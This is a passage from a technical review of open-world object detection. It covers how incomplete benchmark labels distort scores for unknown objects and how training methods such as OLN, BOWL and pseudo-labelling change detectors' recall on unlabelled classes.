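If the same photographs also contained ten bollards that nobody had labelled, Detector B could miss them all and its unknown recall would still be 0.3.

If the detector labels five of the bollards "dog", its wilderness impact improves from 0.25 to 5/25 = 0.20, because the bollards are unlabeled and the five boxes count as ordinary false alarms. With complete labels, there would be ten wrong names and the score would be 10/20 = 0.50.

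Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that test images need complete labels, and that Pascal VOC is unsuitable because annotators boxed only 20 classes. *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022) used GraspNet-1Billion, a completely labelled dataset, for the same reason.

In *Beyond Known Objects* (May 2026), Zhang, Lu and Betz measured how much the labels matter. They introduced COCO-Open, a revision of the COCO-Mixed test set from *Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection* (2023). The known objects are those in COCO's 80 classes, and all other foreground objects are unknown. One annotator added missing boxes, such as those around traffic cones, and a second checked them. The number of labelled unknown objects rose from 433 to 1,853, although the number of images fell from 897 to 890.

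Zhang and colleagues ran the same five detectors, all able to mark objects as unknown, on both sets:

| Detector | Unknown recall, COCO-Mixed | Unknown recall, COCO-Open | Open-set error, COCO-Mixed | Open-set error, COCO-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 17.8% | 13.5% | 1,296 | 3,755 |
| CAT | 15.9% | 9.6% | 1,343 | 4,131 |
| PROB | 46.9% | 37.6% | 770 | 1,855 |
| HYP-OW | 48.7% | 37.5% | 326 | 881 |
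| NAN-SPOT | 48.1% | 39.2% | 104 | 308 |

Every detector had lower recall with the fuller labels, so the objects that the earlier annotators left out were probably harder to find than the ones they boxed. Wilderness impact roughly tripled. NAN-SPOT, which Zhang and colleagues designed, also replaced HYP-OW in first place. Its lead is small, and a test set from another group would allow a fairer comparison.

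The absolute open-set error counts boxes, although papers often describe it as a number of objects. CAT's 4,131 errors are more than twice the number of unknown objects in COCO-Open, so some objects must have received several wrong boxes.

COCO-Open doesn't separate known unknowns from true unknowns. Many of its unknown objects are probably known unknowns, since the detectors were trained on COCO images that contain unlabeled objects such as traffic cones.

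On LVIS, the best unknown recall was only 18.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low figures to gaps in the LVIS labels, but these gaps can explain only part of the result. Recall doesn't penalise false positives, so a correct box on an unlabelled object lowers recall only by using up one of the 100 boxes allowed per image. LVIS may also contain more objects that are hard to find.

### Listed classes have gaps too

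Even the objects that annotators were asked to find are often unlabelled. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had annotators search four datasets again for the classes already on each dataset's list. In the study, published in September 2026, annotators first marked every possible object with a point, then others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people judged each object's class. Experts separately checked 600 random images from each dataset (500 for Cityscapes) and counted the objects missing from the old and new labels:

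| Dataset | Objects missing from the original labels | Objects missing from the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The KITTI figure is high partly because the experts counted objects in regions that the dataset's creators had marked "don't care". Most of the missing objects were small, partly hidden or tightly packed. On COCO, the new labels added 16,219 objects, but Penquitt and colleagues kept only the 2,685 that were at least 40 pixels high and whose class the annotators largely agreed on.

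The new labels changed the detectors' scores much more than their ranking. On COCO, Faster R-CNN's AP fell from 47.1 to 43.1, and its average recall with ten boxes per image fell from 60.6% to 54.8%. So the miss rates Miller and colleagues measured with COCO's original labels are probably too low.

These figures are for known classes, so they aren't miss rates for unknown objects. Penquitt and colleagues also re-annotated the training images of VOC, KITTI and Cityscapes and found missing boxes, so standard detectors trained on the original labels learned to treat some cars and people as background. For COCO they re-annotated only the validation images, so the extent of missing boxes in its training images can only be inferred.

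### Which unknown objects should count

Labeling every object in an image requires deciding what counts as an object. Hosoya and colleagues argue that detecting every unknown object is an ill-posed task because nobody can make that decision in general. An image classifier only has to determine whether a whole picture belongs to a known class, while a detector must also select which parts of the picture to report. A car has wheels, mirrors and headlights, and whether each of these counts as a separate object depends on what the detector is for.

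Hosoya and colleagues propose limiting the task to unknown classes within a stated group. An app for identifying animals should report an unfamiliar animal, but it can ignore an unfamiliar chair. Researchers can then label the test images completely and compute average precision for unknown objects as they do for known ones. When Hosoya and colleagues tested this with animals, vehicles, birds and traffic signs, detectors that had done well on the two older scores were no better than a simple baseline. The baseline marked a standard detector's box as unknown if its class scores were uncertain.

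Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024), in *Open-set object detection*, accept the argument but consider a single group too narrow for driving. They built OpenImagesRoad from 228,153 road images in Open Images, with classes from several groups. Within each group, they treated the more common classes as known and the rest as unknown, which gave 50 known and 113 unknown classes. They left out parts of objects, such as clothing, and put every image with an unknown object in the validation or test set, so that, as far as the labels show, detectors never see the unknown classes in training.

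Ammar and colleagues also point out a weakness in average precision for unknown objects. A detector that boxes every unknown animal but labels each one as a known animal scores zero, the same as a detector that finds none of them.

Limiting the task to related classes makes it easier to score but leaves out the unknown objects that least resemble the training classes. If the task covers only animals and vehicles, missing a mattress on the road doesn't count as an error. Zhang and colleagues chose a broader scope for COCO-Open and removed images in which annotators couldn't settle what to box, such as a bowl of soup with pieces of vegetable. Removing these images reduces disputes but doesn't provide a general definition of what to box.

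A third option is to define the scope by risk. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) counts an object if it blocks, or is about to block, a path the car could take, and is either of an uncommon class or an unusual example of a common one. A mattress on the road qualifies, but a tree beside the road doesn't. This seems the most useful of the three definitions for a car, though it would need rewriting for a medical scanner.

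### Recall on unusual objects

CODA contains 1,500 road scenes with 5,937 such objects, including dogs, strollers, traffic cones and barriers. Over 90% belong to classes outside the usual driving lists. Li and colleagues ignored class labels in their main test, so any well-placed box counted as a detection. A RetinaNet trained on the driving dataset BDD100K did best, with an average recall of 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on BDD100K's validation images. At an IoU of 0.5 alone, it found 23.2% of the CODA objects.

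These detectors are now at least four years old, and their results look worse than they would on ordinary roads because of how Li and colleagues chose most of the scenes. For 1,057 of the scenes, they used lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, to find possible obstacles, then discarded any that an existing detector had boxed as a common class. People checked what remained. The filter removed ordinary cars, but it also removed unusual objects that the detector had mislabeled as a common class, so the remaining collection was rich in objects that detectors tend to miss. CODA is useful for comparing detectors on hard cases, but 12.8% is not an estimate of how often a car's detector would notice an obstacle.

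Detectors trained on BDD100K did best on the uncommon classes, with an average recall of up to 9.7%. Li and colleagues attribute this to BDD100K having the longest class list of the three training datasets they compared, but the datasets also contain different images, so the comparison can't establish the cause. BDD100K's annotators may even have labelled some of the uncommon classes, because "uncommon" meant absent from the list of another dataset, SODA10M. The detector's design also mattered. Among detectors trained on SODA10M, RetinaNet had a higher average recall (11.9%) than Cascade R-CNN (8.3%), a relative of Faster R-CNN. But RetinaNet output about four times as many boxes, and the two were almost equal when limited to ten boxes per image.

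*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) starts from an older benchmark, not from images selected by what a detector had missed. In the older benchmark, researchers train a detector on VOC or BDD100K and run it on COCO and Open Images pictures that supposedly contain only unknown objects. They then test how well a method can tell the detector's boxes on known objects from its boxes on these pictures, so pictures where the detector outputs no boxes don't affect the result. Montoya and colleagues found that a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K output no boxes in 59% of the Open Images pictures. Some of the pictures also contained people and other known objects.

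They removed those pictures, added others and used the labelled boxes to measure unknown recall. For detectors trained on VOC, they sorted the pictures into two groups. The "near" group has objects that resemble VOC classes, such as foxes, zebras and laptops, and the "far" group has no such objects. The pictures for detectors trained on BDD100K formed a third group, "farther", because they looked least like the training images.

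Averaged over several detector designs, unknown recall was about 14% in the near group. In the farther group, it was about 3% with some methods of marking boxes as unknown and 9% with others. Some of the remaining 86% of near objects did get a box but were labeled as a known class, a mistake detectors made less often with farther objects. Montoya and colleagues still conclude that the detectors ignored most unknown objects, especially the less familiar ones. The figures also depend on the score threshold, which the researchers set for the best performance on known objects. With a lower threshold, the detectors could report more unknown objects.

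The drop from near to farther may reflect more than lower similarity to the training objects. The farther group also involves a different training dataset, made up of street scenes, so the class list and the background changed too. The near and far groups are easier to compare because they share the same VOC-trained detectors, but they contain different objects. A detector may find zebras more often because it has learned from horses, or because zebras are large and stand in the open. Retraining the detector without horses and testing it on the same zebras would help separate these explanations.

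## Experiments that remove labels or change how background is taught

Training improves a detector by reducing its loss, a number that grows with the detector's mistakes. Scoring an unlabelled object as an object adds to the loss, so training discourages the detector from finding such objects. Researchers have measured this harm either by deleting labels and retraining, or by keeping the images but changing which regions count as background.

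### How an unlabelled object becomes a negative example

Let *p* be the detector's score, between 0 and 1, for a region containing an object. The target *t* is 1 if the region overlaps a labelled box well enough and 0 otherwise. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is

*L* = −*t* ln *p* − (1 − *t*) ln(1 − *p*).

For a region that counts as background, *t* is 0, which leaves

*L* = −ln(1 − *p*).

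In Faster R-CNN's proposal network, *p* is the objectness score. RetinaNet scores each listed class separately and applies the same formula to each score, so *p* could be its score for "bicycle".

An unlabelled wheelbarrow and a patch of bare wall have the same loss if they get the same score. But the wheelbarrow will often score higher because it looks more like the listed objects, and a higher score means a larger loss. The loss is 0.01 at a score of *p* = 0.01 and 2.30 at *p* = 0.9. If the labels were complete, a developer would want this, since a high score on background would be a real mistake.

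The wheelbarrow's influence also depends on how the detector selects its negative examples. Faster R-CNN's proposal network samples them at random. If it draws 128 negatives from about 21,600 anchors, ten anchors around the wheelbarrow will supply a negative example about once in every 17 passes over the image. Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018) argue in *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* that missing labels therefore do the proposal network little harm. The classifier is more exposed to missing labels because it trains on regions the proposal network has already selected for looking like objects. When they deleted 30% of the boxes used to train the proposal network but kept them all for the classifier, the detector performed as well as before. They tested only known classes, so missing labels could still make the proposal network worse at finding unknown ones.

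RetinaNet doesn't sample. It trains on every anchor, and most of those cover plain background. To keep these easy cases from dominating the total, it uses focal loss, which *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) introduced together with the detector. With the usual setting, and apart from a constant, focal loss multiplies the loss of a background region by *p*²:

| | Unlabelled wheelbarrow (*p* = 0.9) | Bare wall (*p* = 0.01) |
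|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 2.30 | 0.01 |
| Focal weight, *p*² | 0.81 | 0.0001 |
| Focal loss | 1.87 | 0.000001 |

Suppose ten of RetinaNet's 163,206 anchors fit the wheelbarrow and score 0.9, while all the others cover plain background and score 0.01. The wheelbarrow then accounts for 1.4% of the total loss with cross-entropy and 99% with focal loss. The example ignores labelled objects and the range of scores in real backgrounds, but it shows how focal loss can concentrate training on objects that annotators didn't label. Focal loss gives an anchor less weight as its score drops, and at *p* = 0.3 the weight is 0.09.

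For this reason, Wu, Bodla and colleagues predicted that focal loss would do harm when labels are missing, but they did not train a detector with it. RetinaNet, which uses focal loss, finds fewer objects of unseen classes than Faster R-CNN, although the two detectors differ in more than their losses.

### Deleting labels and retraining

Deleting an object's box harms the detector both by removing a positive example and by turning the object into a negative example. Two studies from 2018 separated these effects.

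Wu, Bodla and colleagues deleted 30, 40 or 50% of the boxes in Pascal VOC's training images, leaving at least one box in each image, and then retrained the second stage of a Faster R-CNN-type detector. In other runs, they deleted the same share of boxes but ignored any proposal that matched a deleted box, so it counted neither as an object nor as background. Niitani, Akiba and colleagues (2018) ran a similar experiment on COCO in *Sampling Techniques for Large-Scale Object Detection from Sparsely Annotated Objects*. For each class, they selected each image containing it with a probability of 30, 50 or 70% and deleted every box of that class in the selected images.

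| Training images | Labels deleted | AP after deletion | AP with deleted objects ignored | Share of the drop that ignoring recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC (AP with all labels: 81.28) | 30% | 76.75 | 79.26 | 55% |
| | 40% | 74.62 | 77.50 | 43% |
| | 50% | 69.11 | 74.54 | 45% |
| COCO (AP with all labels: 36.75) | 30% | 34.22 | 34.92 | 28% |
| | 50% | 31.69 | 32.73 | 21% |
| | 70% | 27.31 | 28.98 | 18% |

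The VOC figures use an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the COCO figures average over thresholds up to 0.95, so only the shares of the drop can be compared, and only roughly. On VOC, about half of the drop came from teaching the deleted objects as background. On COCO, that share was closer to a fifth, and most of the drop came from the shortage of positive examples. When Niitani and colleagues went further and treated the deleted objects as positive examples, AP at 70% deletion rose to 32.19.

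AP drops less than one might expect when a third or half of the labels are removed. Wu, Bodla and colleagues found that the detector still placed its boxes well but scored them lower. AP depends on the order of the scores, which hardly changed. The gap between the detectors trained with and without the deleted boxes grew as the researchers raised the score threshold. They advise developers to set the threshold separately for each class when labels are missing. In Miller and colleagues' scheme, a well-placed box whose score has dropped below 0.3 is a background classification miss, the most common kind of miss they found on COCO.

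A short calculation shows why the scores fall while their order survives. Suppose annotators boxed a fraction *q* of the dogs, and nothing in the pictures tells the detector which ones. Its expected loss on a dog is

−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. With 70% of the dogs labelled, the best score for a dog is 0.7. That is lower than it should be, but still far above the score for a bare wall. The detector in the VOC experiment behaved roughly like this. It reached an AP of 84 on its own training images, measured against the full labels, so it had not simply memorised the deleted dogs as background.

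For a class with no labels, *q* and the best score are both 0. The detector can then tell a wheelbarrow from a wall only by using what it learned from other classes. The deletion experiments can't replace experiments on unknown objects because they remove only some examples of each known class, and the detector still learns what the class looks like from the rest.

Open Images comes closer to the extreme case, because annotators checked each picture for only about seven of the dataset's classes. About 1% of the pictures with a labelled person also have a labelled ear. Under the usual rule, nearly every ear in the dataset is a negative example for the class "ear". Niitani and colleagues changed only this rule, so that training ignored the "ear" score for regions inside a person's box unless an annotator had checked the picture for ears. They did the same for other parts and belongings, such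 as noses, hats and car tyres. AP rose from 17.5 to 62.6 for ears, from 27.3 to 64.0 for eyes and from 34.7 to 69.6 for noses.

The detector, the images and the positive examples were the same in both runs, so this is unusually direct evidence that false negatives can ruin detection of a class. But the effect varied widely between classes, and scarce labels alone don't explain the variation. Wheels are labelled in about 40% of the pictures with a labelled car, yet their AP rose from 48.3 to 66.4. Gloves and boots are labelled in fewer than 0.1% of the pictures with a labelled person, and their AP fell slightly. Over all 500 classes, AP rose by only 0.7 points.

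Neither study measured recall on classes outside the list. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2022) did so in *Self-Trained Proposal Networks for the Open World*, using COCO images in which only VOC's 20 classes had boxes. They trained Faster R-CNN on all of those boxes, or on a random 50, 25 or 10% of them, and tested it on COCO's other 60 classes. Average recall with 100 boxes per image (AR@100) was 25.1, 24.1, 22.9 and 20.5%, respectively. Removing 90% of the boxes therefore lowered recall by only 4.6 points, and some of that drop must be due to having fewer images, since the training set shrank from 95,000 to 33,000. Missing boxes for known classes seem to matter much less for unknown objects than the classes that annotators never labelled.

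### Training only on regions near labelled objects

Most attempts to fix the background rule use the same test as Inkawhich and colleagues. The detector trains on COCO images with boxes for only VOC's 20 classes, and the test measures its recall on COCO's other 60 classes, whatever label it gives them. Some of the training images contain objects from those 60 classes, such as elephants and laptops, without boxes, so the held-out classes are mostly known unknowns.

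Kim, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Open-World Object Proposals without Learning to Classify*, trained a network to score regions without using background as negative examples. Their Object Localization Network (OLN) has the same two stages as Faster R-CNN, but it predicts how well a region fits an object instead of whether it contains one. The first stage predicts how well centred the region is, and the second predicts its IoU with the nearest labelled box. First-stage training samples only anchors whose IoU with a labelled box exceeds 0.3, so an unlabelled elephant standing apart from every labelled object is never a negative example. At test time, the final score is the geometric mean of the two predictions.

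On the 60 held-out classes, OLN's AR@100 was 7.3 points higher than Faster R-CNN's. Changing only the loss function, while keeping the old targets of 1 for listed objects and 0 for background, left the proposal network's recall at about 20%. The gain must therefore come from the new targets or from the choice of regions.

OLN also did better on RoboNet, a collection of pictures of objects in bins in front of robots. Kim and colleagues boxed every object in the test pictures, so they could measure precision as well as recall. OLN's AP was 13 to 16 points higher than the standard approach's. Many of these objects looked unlike anything in COCO. A detector can't have learned to reject a kind of object that its training pictures never contained, so part of OLN's advantage must have another source. Kim and colleagues believe that a classifier comes to rely too heavily on the features of the listed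 classes.

Leaving background out of training can lower precision. *Exploring Transformers for Open-world Instance Segmentation* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compares OLN with Mask R-CNN on UVO, a set of video frames in which annotators outlined every object. When both detectors were trained on COCO, OLN had a higher AR@100 than Mask R-CNN (42.1% vs. 36.7%) but a lower AP (14.0% vs. 20.7%). OLN, which had never trained on plain background, gave high scores to parts of objects and other regions that no annotator would outline.

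Older experiments on VOC showed a similar problem. Wu, Bodla and colleagues tried discarding every negative example that didn't overlap a labelled box. With 30% of the boxes deleted, AP dropped to 74.68, lower than with the false negatives left in. Their soft sampling method instead keeps regions far from labelled boxes but gives them about a quarter of the weight. It raised AP from 76.75 to 78.24, but did not help when Niitani and colleagues tried it on COCO.

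### Finding out which regions really are background

If false negatives do harm and true negatives are useful, a better fix would separate the two. Singh, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background*, look for patches that occur in many pictures, which they assume show things like sky, grass, brick and concrete. They cut the pictures into small squares and use DINO, a network trained without labels, to convert each square into a list of numbers. They group similar squares and take one example from each of the 1,000 largest groups. During training, a region that closely resembles one of these examples gets a target of 0. Regions near labelled objects keep their OLN targets, and the algorithm ignores everything else.

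The resulting detector, BOWL, reached an AR@100 of 37.5% on the held-out classes, compared with 33.2% for OLN and 27.3% for a Faster R-CNN that only separates objects from background. BOWL has the same architecture as OLN, so its 4.3-point gain over OLN comes from the added negative examples. These help because AR@100 allows only 100 boxes per image, so every box that OLN puts on a stretch of wall takes the place of one that might have covered an unknown object, such as a laptop.

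Using background patches matters more than how they are chosen. A much simpler rule, which treats regions with few edges as background, gave 36.2%. The benefit shrank when more classes had labels. BOWL's lead over OLN was 0.9 points when all 80 COCO classes were labelled and LVIS's other 1,123 classes were held out.

*Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) instead creates training pictures that are free of unlabelled objects, which it calls "hidden objects". Its method, LDET, cuts out the labelled objects and pastes them onto backgrounds that contain no other objects, so the classifier can correctly treat everything outside the boxes as background. Because these pictures look artificial, LDET also trains on real ones, using a separate procedure. The researchers acknowledge that LDET may still miss objects that look very different from the known ones.

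### Turning unlabelled objects into positive examples

A detector can also generate the missing labels itself. *Open-World Instance Segmentation* (Wang, Feiszli and colleagues, 2022) introduced GGN, which first learns whether neighbouring pixels belong to the same object. It learns this only from labelled objects, and its predictions elsewhere don't count towards the loss. GGN then uses its predictions across the whole picture to divide it into segments, and the best segments become pseudo-labels, or machine-made labels, for training an ordinary detector. This can turn an unlabelled elephant from a negative example into a positive one, but wrong segmentation can do the same to a patch of carpet.

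Wu, Jiang and colleagues applied pseudo-labels to a descendant of DETR called Deformable DETR. They first built SWORD, a modified version in which the classifier's errors no longer alter the rest of the network. They then added SWORD's most confident boxes to the human labels and trained an unmodified Deformable DETR on both. Their comparison puts several of the repairs side by side, using the 60 held-out classes:

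| Detector | Change from normal training | AR@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | None | 23.5% |
| LDET | Objects pasted onto empty backgrounds | 30.8% |
| GGN | Pseudo-labels from pixel grouping | 31.6% |
| OLN | Score for fit, no background examples | 33.5% |
| GGN with OLN | Both changes | 37.2% |
| Deformable DETR | None | 27.4% |
| Deformable DETR | Pseudo-labels from SWORD | 40.0% |

GGN's advantage also depends on object size. In Singh and colleagues' tests, it had higher recall on large unseen objects than OLN or BOWL (63.8% against 58.6% for both), but its recall on small ones was only 11.8%, little better than the ordinary detector's 10.8%. A small object that is wrongly grouped may never receive a pseudo-label.

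These methods assume that people labelled every object of the known classes. Han, Kim and Park (2026), in *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection*, a study from August 2026, drop that assumption. They deleted between 18 and 66% of the known-class labels and retrained several detectors that can mark objects as "unknown". The known classes were VOC's 20, and the figures below give unknown recall:

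| Labels deleted | PROB | OrthogonalDet | CROWD | DPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 24.6% | 57.9% | not reported |
| 18.3% | 18.3% | 17.1% | 45.5% | 55.3% |
| 38.8% | 18.3% | 19.2% | 49.8% | 51.9% |
| 65.8% | 17.9% | 12.4% | 40.7% | 45.6% |

The researchers' own fix, DPOD, builds on CROWD. It runs on several altered copies of each picture and turns consistent predictions of known classes into pseudo-labels. It also pseudo-labels a region as an unknown object if the region looks like an object but gets different class scores in two copies. The idea is that a detector should be uncertain how to classify an object outside its known classes.

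DPOD beat CROWD at every level of deletion, but the size of the gain is uncertain. CROWD found more unknown objects with 39% of the labels missing than with 18%, which suggests that differences of a few points could be due to chance. With 39% missing, DPOD led by only 2.1 points, and a small change to the setting that defines "different class scores" lowered DPOD's recall to 46.3%, below CROWD's. PROB's recall barely fell even when two thirds of the labels were missing, although it found far fewer unknown objects to begin with. The effect of missing labels therefore depends partly on the detector's design.

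### What a successful repair reveals about the cause

OLN stops using unlabelled objects as negatives, and it also replaces the classification score with a prediction of how well a box fits an object. Its success is often taken as proof that detectors miss unknown objects because training presents them as background, but either change could account for the gain.

Kim and colleagues ran a control that helps to separate them. They trained Faster R-CNN again, using the boxes of the 60 held-out classes to keep those objects out of the negative examples. The detector still had its classifier and no positive examples of the held-out classes. They scored each detector by the area under the curve of average recall against the number of boxes allowed. OLN beat the normal Faster R-CNN by 4.9 points and the filtered one by 3.0. Filtering out the false negatives reduced OLN's advantage by 1.9 points,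 or about two fifths.

That figure is only an estimate. The filter could not protect objects outside COCO's 80 classes, such as wheelbarrows, so they remained negative examples, and a perfect filter might have achieved more. The filter also discarded any negative region that overlapped a held-out object even slightly. This removed some real background, which may have hurt the detector's performance. Still, the result is consistent with a before-and-after study of another detector, described later, in which background suppression explains less than half of the measured loss.

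Konan, Liang and Yin (2022), in *Extending One-Stage Detection with Open-World Proposals*, found an even smaller effect with a filter that doesn't need the held-out boxes. They used FCOS, a detector that predicts a box directly from each position on the feature map. When FCOS scored an unlabelled position as almost certain to lie on an object, training left that position out of the background loss. AR@100 on held-out classes rose from 26.9 to 27.8% on COCO and didn't rise on LVIS, where they had expected many unlabelled objects. They had also chosen the filter's settings partly by their results on the held-out COCO classes, so the 0.9-point gain may be overstated. This is a weak test, though, because if the detector already gives elephants low scores, the filter will leave them in the background loss.

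Other experiments changed the influence of the classifier while leaving the human labels alone. Kim and colleagues put a classifier back into OLN's second stage, and, as Konan and colleagues report, AR@100 on held-out classes fell from 32.7 to 26.5%. Inkawhich and colleagues varied the classifier's influence gradually in a detector that has both kinds of score:

| Weight of the classifier | AR@100, held-out classes | AR@100, known classes |
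|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9% | 58.9% |
| 0.10 | 37.1% | 60.9% |
| 0.25 | 33.7% | 62.1% |
| 0.50 | 29.6% | 62.8% |

As the detector relied more on classification, it found fewer unseen objects and more known ones. The weight on classification controls both how much the classifier affects training and how much it counts in the final score, so the experiment can't show whether the classifier damaged what the network had learned or only ranked the unseen objects too low.

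Wu, Jiang and colleagues come closer to testing the first possibility. In SWORD, the classifier still learns to reject unlabelled objects, but a block prevents its errors from changing the features that the rest of the network uses. In their step-by-step comparison on UVO, adding the block to a detector trained on 20 classes raised AR@100 for unseen objects from 25.3 to 34.1%. With 80 labelled classes, the gain was only 3.7 points. A smaller gain would be expected if unlabelled objects were the problem, because labelling more classes leaves fewer of them in the same pictures. But SWORD also has components that predict IoU, and the comparison doesn't clearly separate their contribution from that of the block. With 20 training classes, the block also reduced AP over all objects from 19.1 to 13.1, until the researchers added another training step to teach the difference between objects and background.

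The pseudo-label experiments avoid the problem of the changed score. The Deformable DETR that rose from 27.4 to 40.0% kept the same architecture, including its classifier, and only the labels changed. This is strong evidence that the labels limit how many unknown objects a detector finds, and that a detector with an ordinary classifier can do much better. LDET suggests the same, since it keeps a classifier and gains about as much over Mask R-CNN as OLN gained over Faster R-CNN. However, LDET also changes the surroundings in which the detector learns, because it pastes objects onto artificial backgrounds.

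Even perfect filtering would leave the detector without examples of the missing classes. In Singh and colleagues' comparison, BOWL reaches 37.5%, far below the 52.6% of an "oracle" Faster R-CNN, presumably one trained with the held-out classes labelled. A pseudo-label around an elephant removes a false negative, but it also gives the detector a new kind of object to learn from. Some of the benefit therefore comes from training on more classes, and would remain even if unlabelled objects had never counted as background.

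## Experiments that vary how many kinds of object are labelled

Labelling more classes gives a detector more kinds of object to learn from and means that it learns to treat fewer objects as background. Researchers measure how much this helps it detect unlabelled classes by varying the number of labelled classes and testing the detector on held-out ones.

Two studies examined in depth how the number of labelled classes affects the detection of novel objects. Michaelis, Bethge and Ecker (2022), in *A Broad Dataset is All You Need for One-Shot Object Detection*, tested whether a detector could find and recognise an unfamiliar object. They report that training on enough classes nearly closes the performance gap between held-out and trained classes. Wang, Mahajan and Ramanathan (2020), in *What leads to generalization of object proposals?*, tested only whether a detector could draw a box around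 an unfamiliar object. They found that training on a well-chosen half of a long class list works almost as well as training on the whole list.

### Finding a class from one example

In one-shot detection, the user supplies a picture of one object, such as a casserole dish, and the detector searches a new image for objects of the same class. Michaelis and colleagues adapted Faster R-CNN to this task. Their detector runs the same backbone on both pictures and computes how much the example differs from each part of the new image. The proposal network and the classifier then use these differences alongside the usual features. The classifier only has to decide whether a region shows the example's class, so researchers can test it on any class.

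Michaelis and colleagues divided each dataset's classes into four groups, trained on three and held out the fourth. They repeated this until every class had been in the held-out group once. They deleted the boxes of the held-out classes but kept the pictures, which makes these classes known unknowns. The table gives AP at an IoU of 0.5:

| Dataset | Training classes | AP, trained classes | AP, held-out classes | Held-out as a share of trained |
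|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 15 | 82.7 | 37.6 | 45% |
| COCO | 60 | 49.7 | 22.8 | 46% |
| Objects365 | 274 | 19.4 | 14.8 | 76% |
| LVIS | 902 | 31.5 | 28.0 | 89% |

The ratio in the last column can be higher because the detector is better at held-out classes or worse at trained ones. Objects365 has a much higher ratio than COCO but a lower AP on held-out classes. The AP figures aren't directly comparable either, because each dataset has its own test images and classes.

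The task measures how well a detector matches objects to the example, as well as how well it finds them. A detector could box every casserole dish in a kitchen and still score badly because it couldn't tell them from saucepans. Michaelis and colleagues tested how much the example mattered by replacing it with a black image. On COCO, AP for held-out classes fell from 22.8 to 4.4, so most of the score depended on the example. On VOC, it fell only from 37.6 to 33.2. A VOC picture has about three labelled objects on average, usually of one or two classes, so a detector can do well by boxing whatever stands out.

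In sample outputs, Michaelis and colleagues saw mostly well-placed boxes, even on unfamiliar objects, and most of the mistakes were in classification. Some of the rise from 46 to 89% may therefore reflect better matching. For a robot that only has to notice an obstacle, the figures probably overstate the benefit of a longer class list.

### Spreading the same labels over more classes

Datasets with more classes are often larger in other ways too. The version of Objects365 in this study has 28 million boxes, over 30 times as many as COCO. Michaelis and colleagues therefore also varied the number of classes within a single dataset. When they trained on fewer than 100 of the classes in LVIS or Objects365, results were clearly worse on held-out classes than on trained ones, as on COCO. Adding classes improved results on held-out classes, while results on trained classes stayed level on LVIS and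 fell on Objects365.

Adding classes this way also adds labelled objects, so Michaelis and colleagues ran a further control that held the number of objects constant. They kept a tenth of the labelled objects in LVIS, either by keeping about 90 classes with all their examples or all 900 or so classes with a tenth of the examples. With 90,000 labels, for instance, this would mean an average of 1,000 examples for each of 90 classes or 100 for each of 900.

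At every budget tested, the detector trained on more classes did clearly better on held-out classes. Once all the classes were included, extra examples brought smaller and smaller gains, but adding classes still helped at the largest number tested.

This is good evidence that variety matters more than quantity, but it doesn't explain why. If the leftover objects stayed in the pictures without boxes, both training sets had the same number of unlabelled objects. In the narrow set, about 810 classes had no labels, so training treated them only as background. In the broad set, every class had some labelled examples to counteract the unlabelled ones. The detector trained on the broad set may have done better because it learned from more kinds of labelled object, or because there were fewer kinds it learned only to reject.

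Jung, Yu and Shim (2025), in *Prompt the Unseen*, found the same pattern in a different kind of system. They connected a vision network to a language model through a small extra layer and trained only that layer, using 1,780 class names. They shrank the training data to between 1 and 50% of its size, either by dropping classes or by keeping every class with fewer examples. Keeping every class gave better results at every size. The system receives the box's coordinates and only has to choose the right name from four options, so the experiment supports the value of variety for recognising objects but doesn't test whether the system can find them.

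### New labels on the same pictures

LVIS uses COCO's images, so Michaelis and colleagues could add classes without changing the images. They again held out a quarter of COCO's classes, removed every LVIS class that matched one of them, and trained on the remaining LVIS labels. AP on the held-out COCO classes rose from 22.8 to 25.0.

The held-out objects were in the training pictures without boxes, so they counted as background in both cases. The gain must therefore have come from the labels on other objects, which makes this the study's cleanest evidence that detectors learn something general from a longer class list.

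The gain is modest, though, and AP on the trained classes fell from 49.7 to 36.2. The ratio of held-out AP to trained AP therefore rose from 46% to 69%. It would have risen to only 50% if AP on the trained classes had stayed at 49.7, so most of the increase came from worse results on those classes.

Michaelis and colleagues don't explain the fall. One likely cause is that LVIS leaves many objects of its listed classes without boxes. Another may be the training procedure, which picks one class at random from those labelled in each picture and uses it as the example. When pictures have more labelled classes, the procedure picks each of COCO's classes less often.

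### Boxes matter more than names

Wang and colleagues measured a detector's average recall, ignoring the names it gave to objects. They used 482 classes from Open Images, training on 432 and testing on the other 50, which included dogs, rifles, swimming pools and wine glasses. They removed every training picture labelled with one of the 50 test classes, but Open Images labels are incomplete, so some test objects probably remained in the training pictures.

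Faster R-CNN reached an AR@100 of 69.4% on the 50 unseen classes, compared with 76.9% when Wang and colleagues trained it on those classes too. It therefore achieved 90% of that recall without any labelled examples of them. This gap is much smaller than the one Michaelis and colleagues found on COCO. The studies use different metrics and datasets, but one would expect this contrast if drawing a box around an unfamiliar object is easier than recognising it.

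The next experiment changed the names and kept the boxes. Open Images arranges its classes in a hierarchy, in which a taxi, for example, is also a vehicle. Wang and colleagues trained detectors on the same pictures and boxes with labels from five levels of this hierarchy. At the top level, every box had the label "object". The last column of the table shows how useful the resulting proposals were for training a second detector on the 50 test classes, using only lists of what each picture contained and no human boxes:

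| Number of labels | AR@100 | AR@1000 | AP of the second detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.7% | 72.0% | 19.5 |
| 86 | 63.4% | 73.0% | 22.6 |
| 270 | 63.7% | 75.2% | 23.1 |
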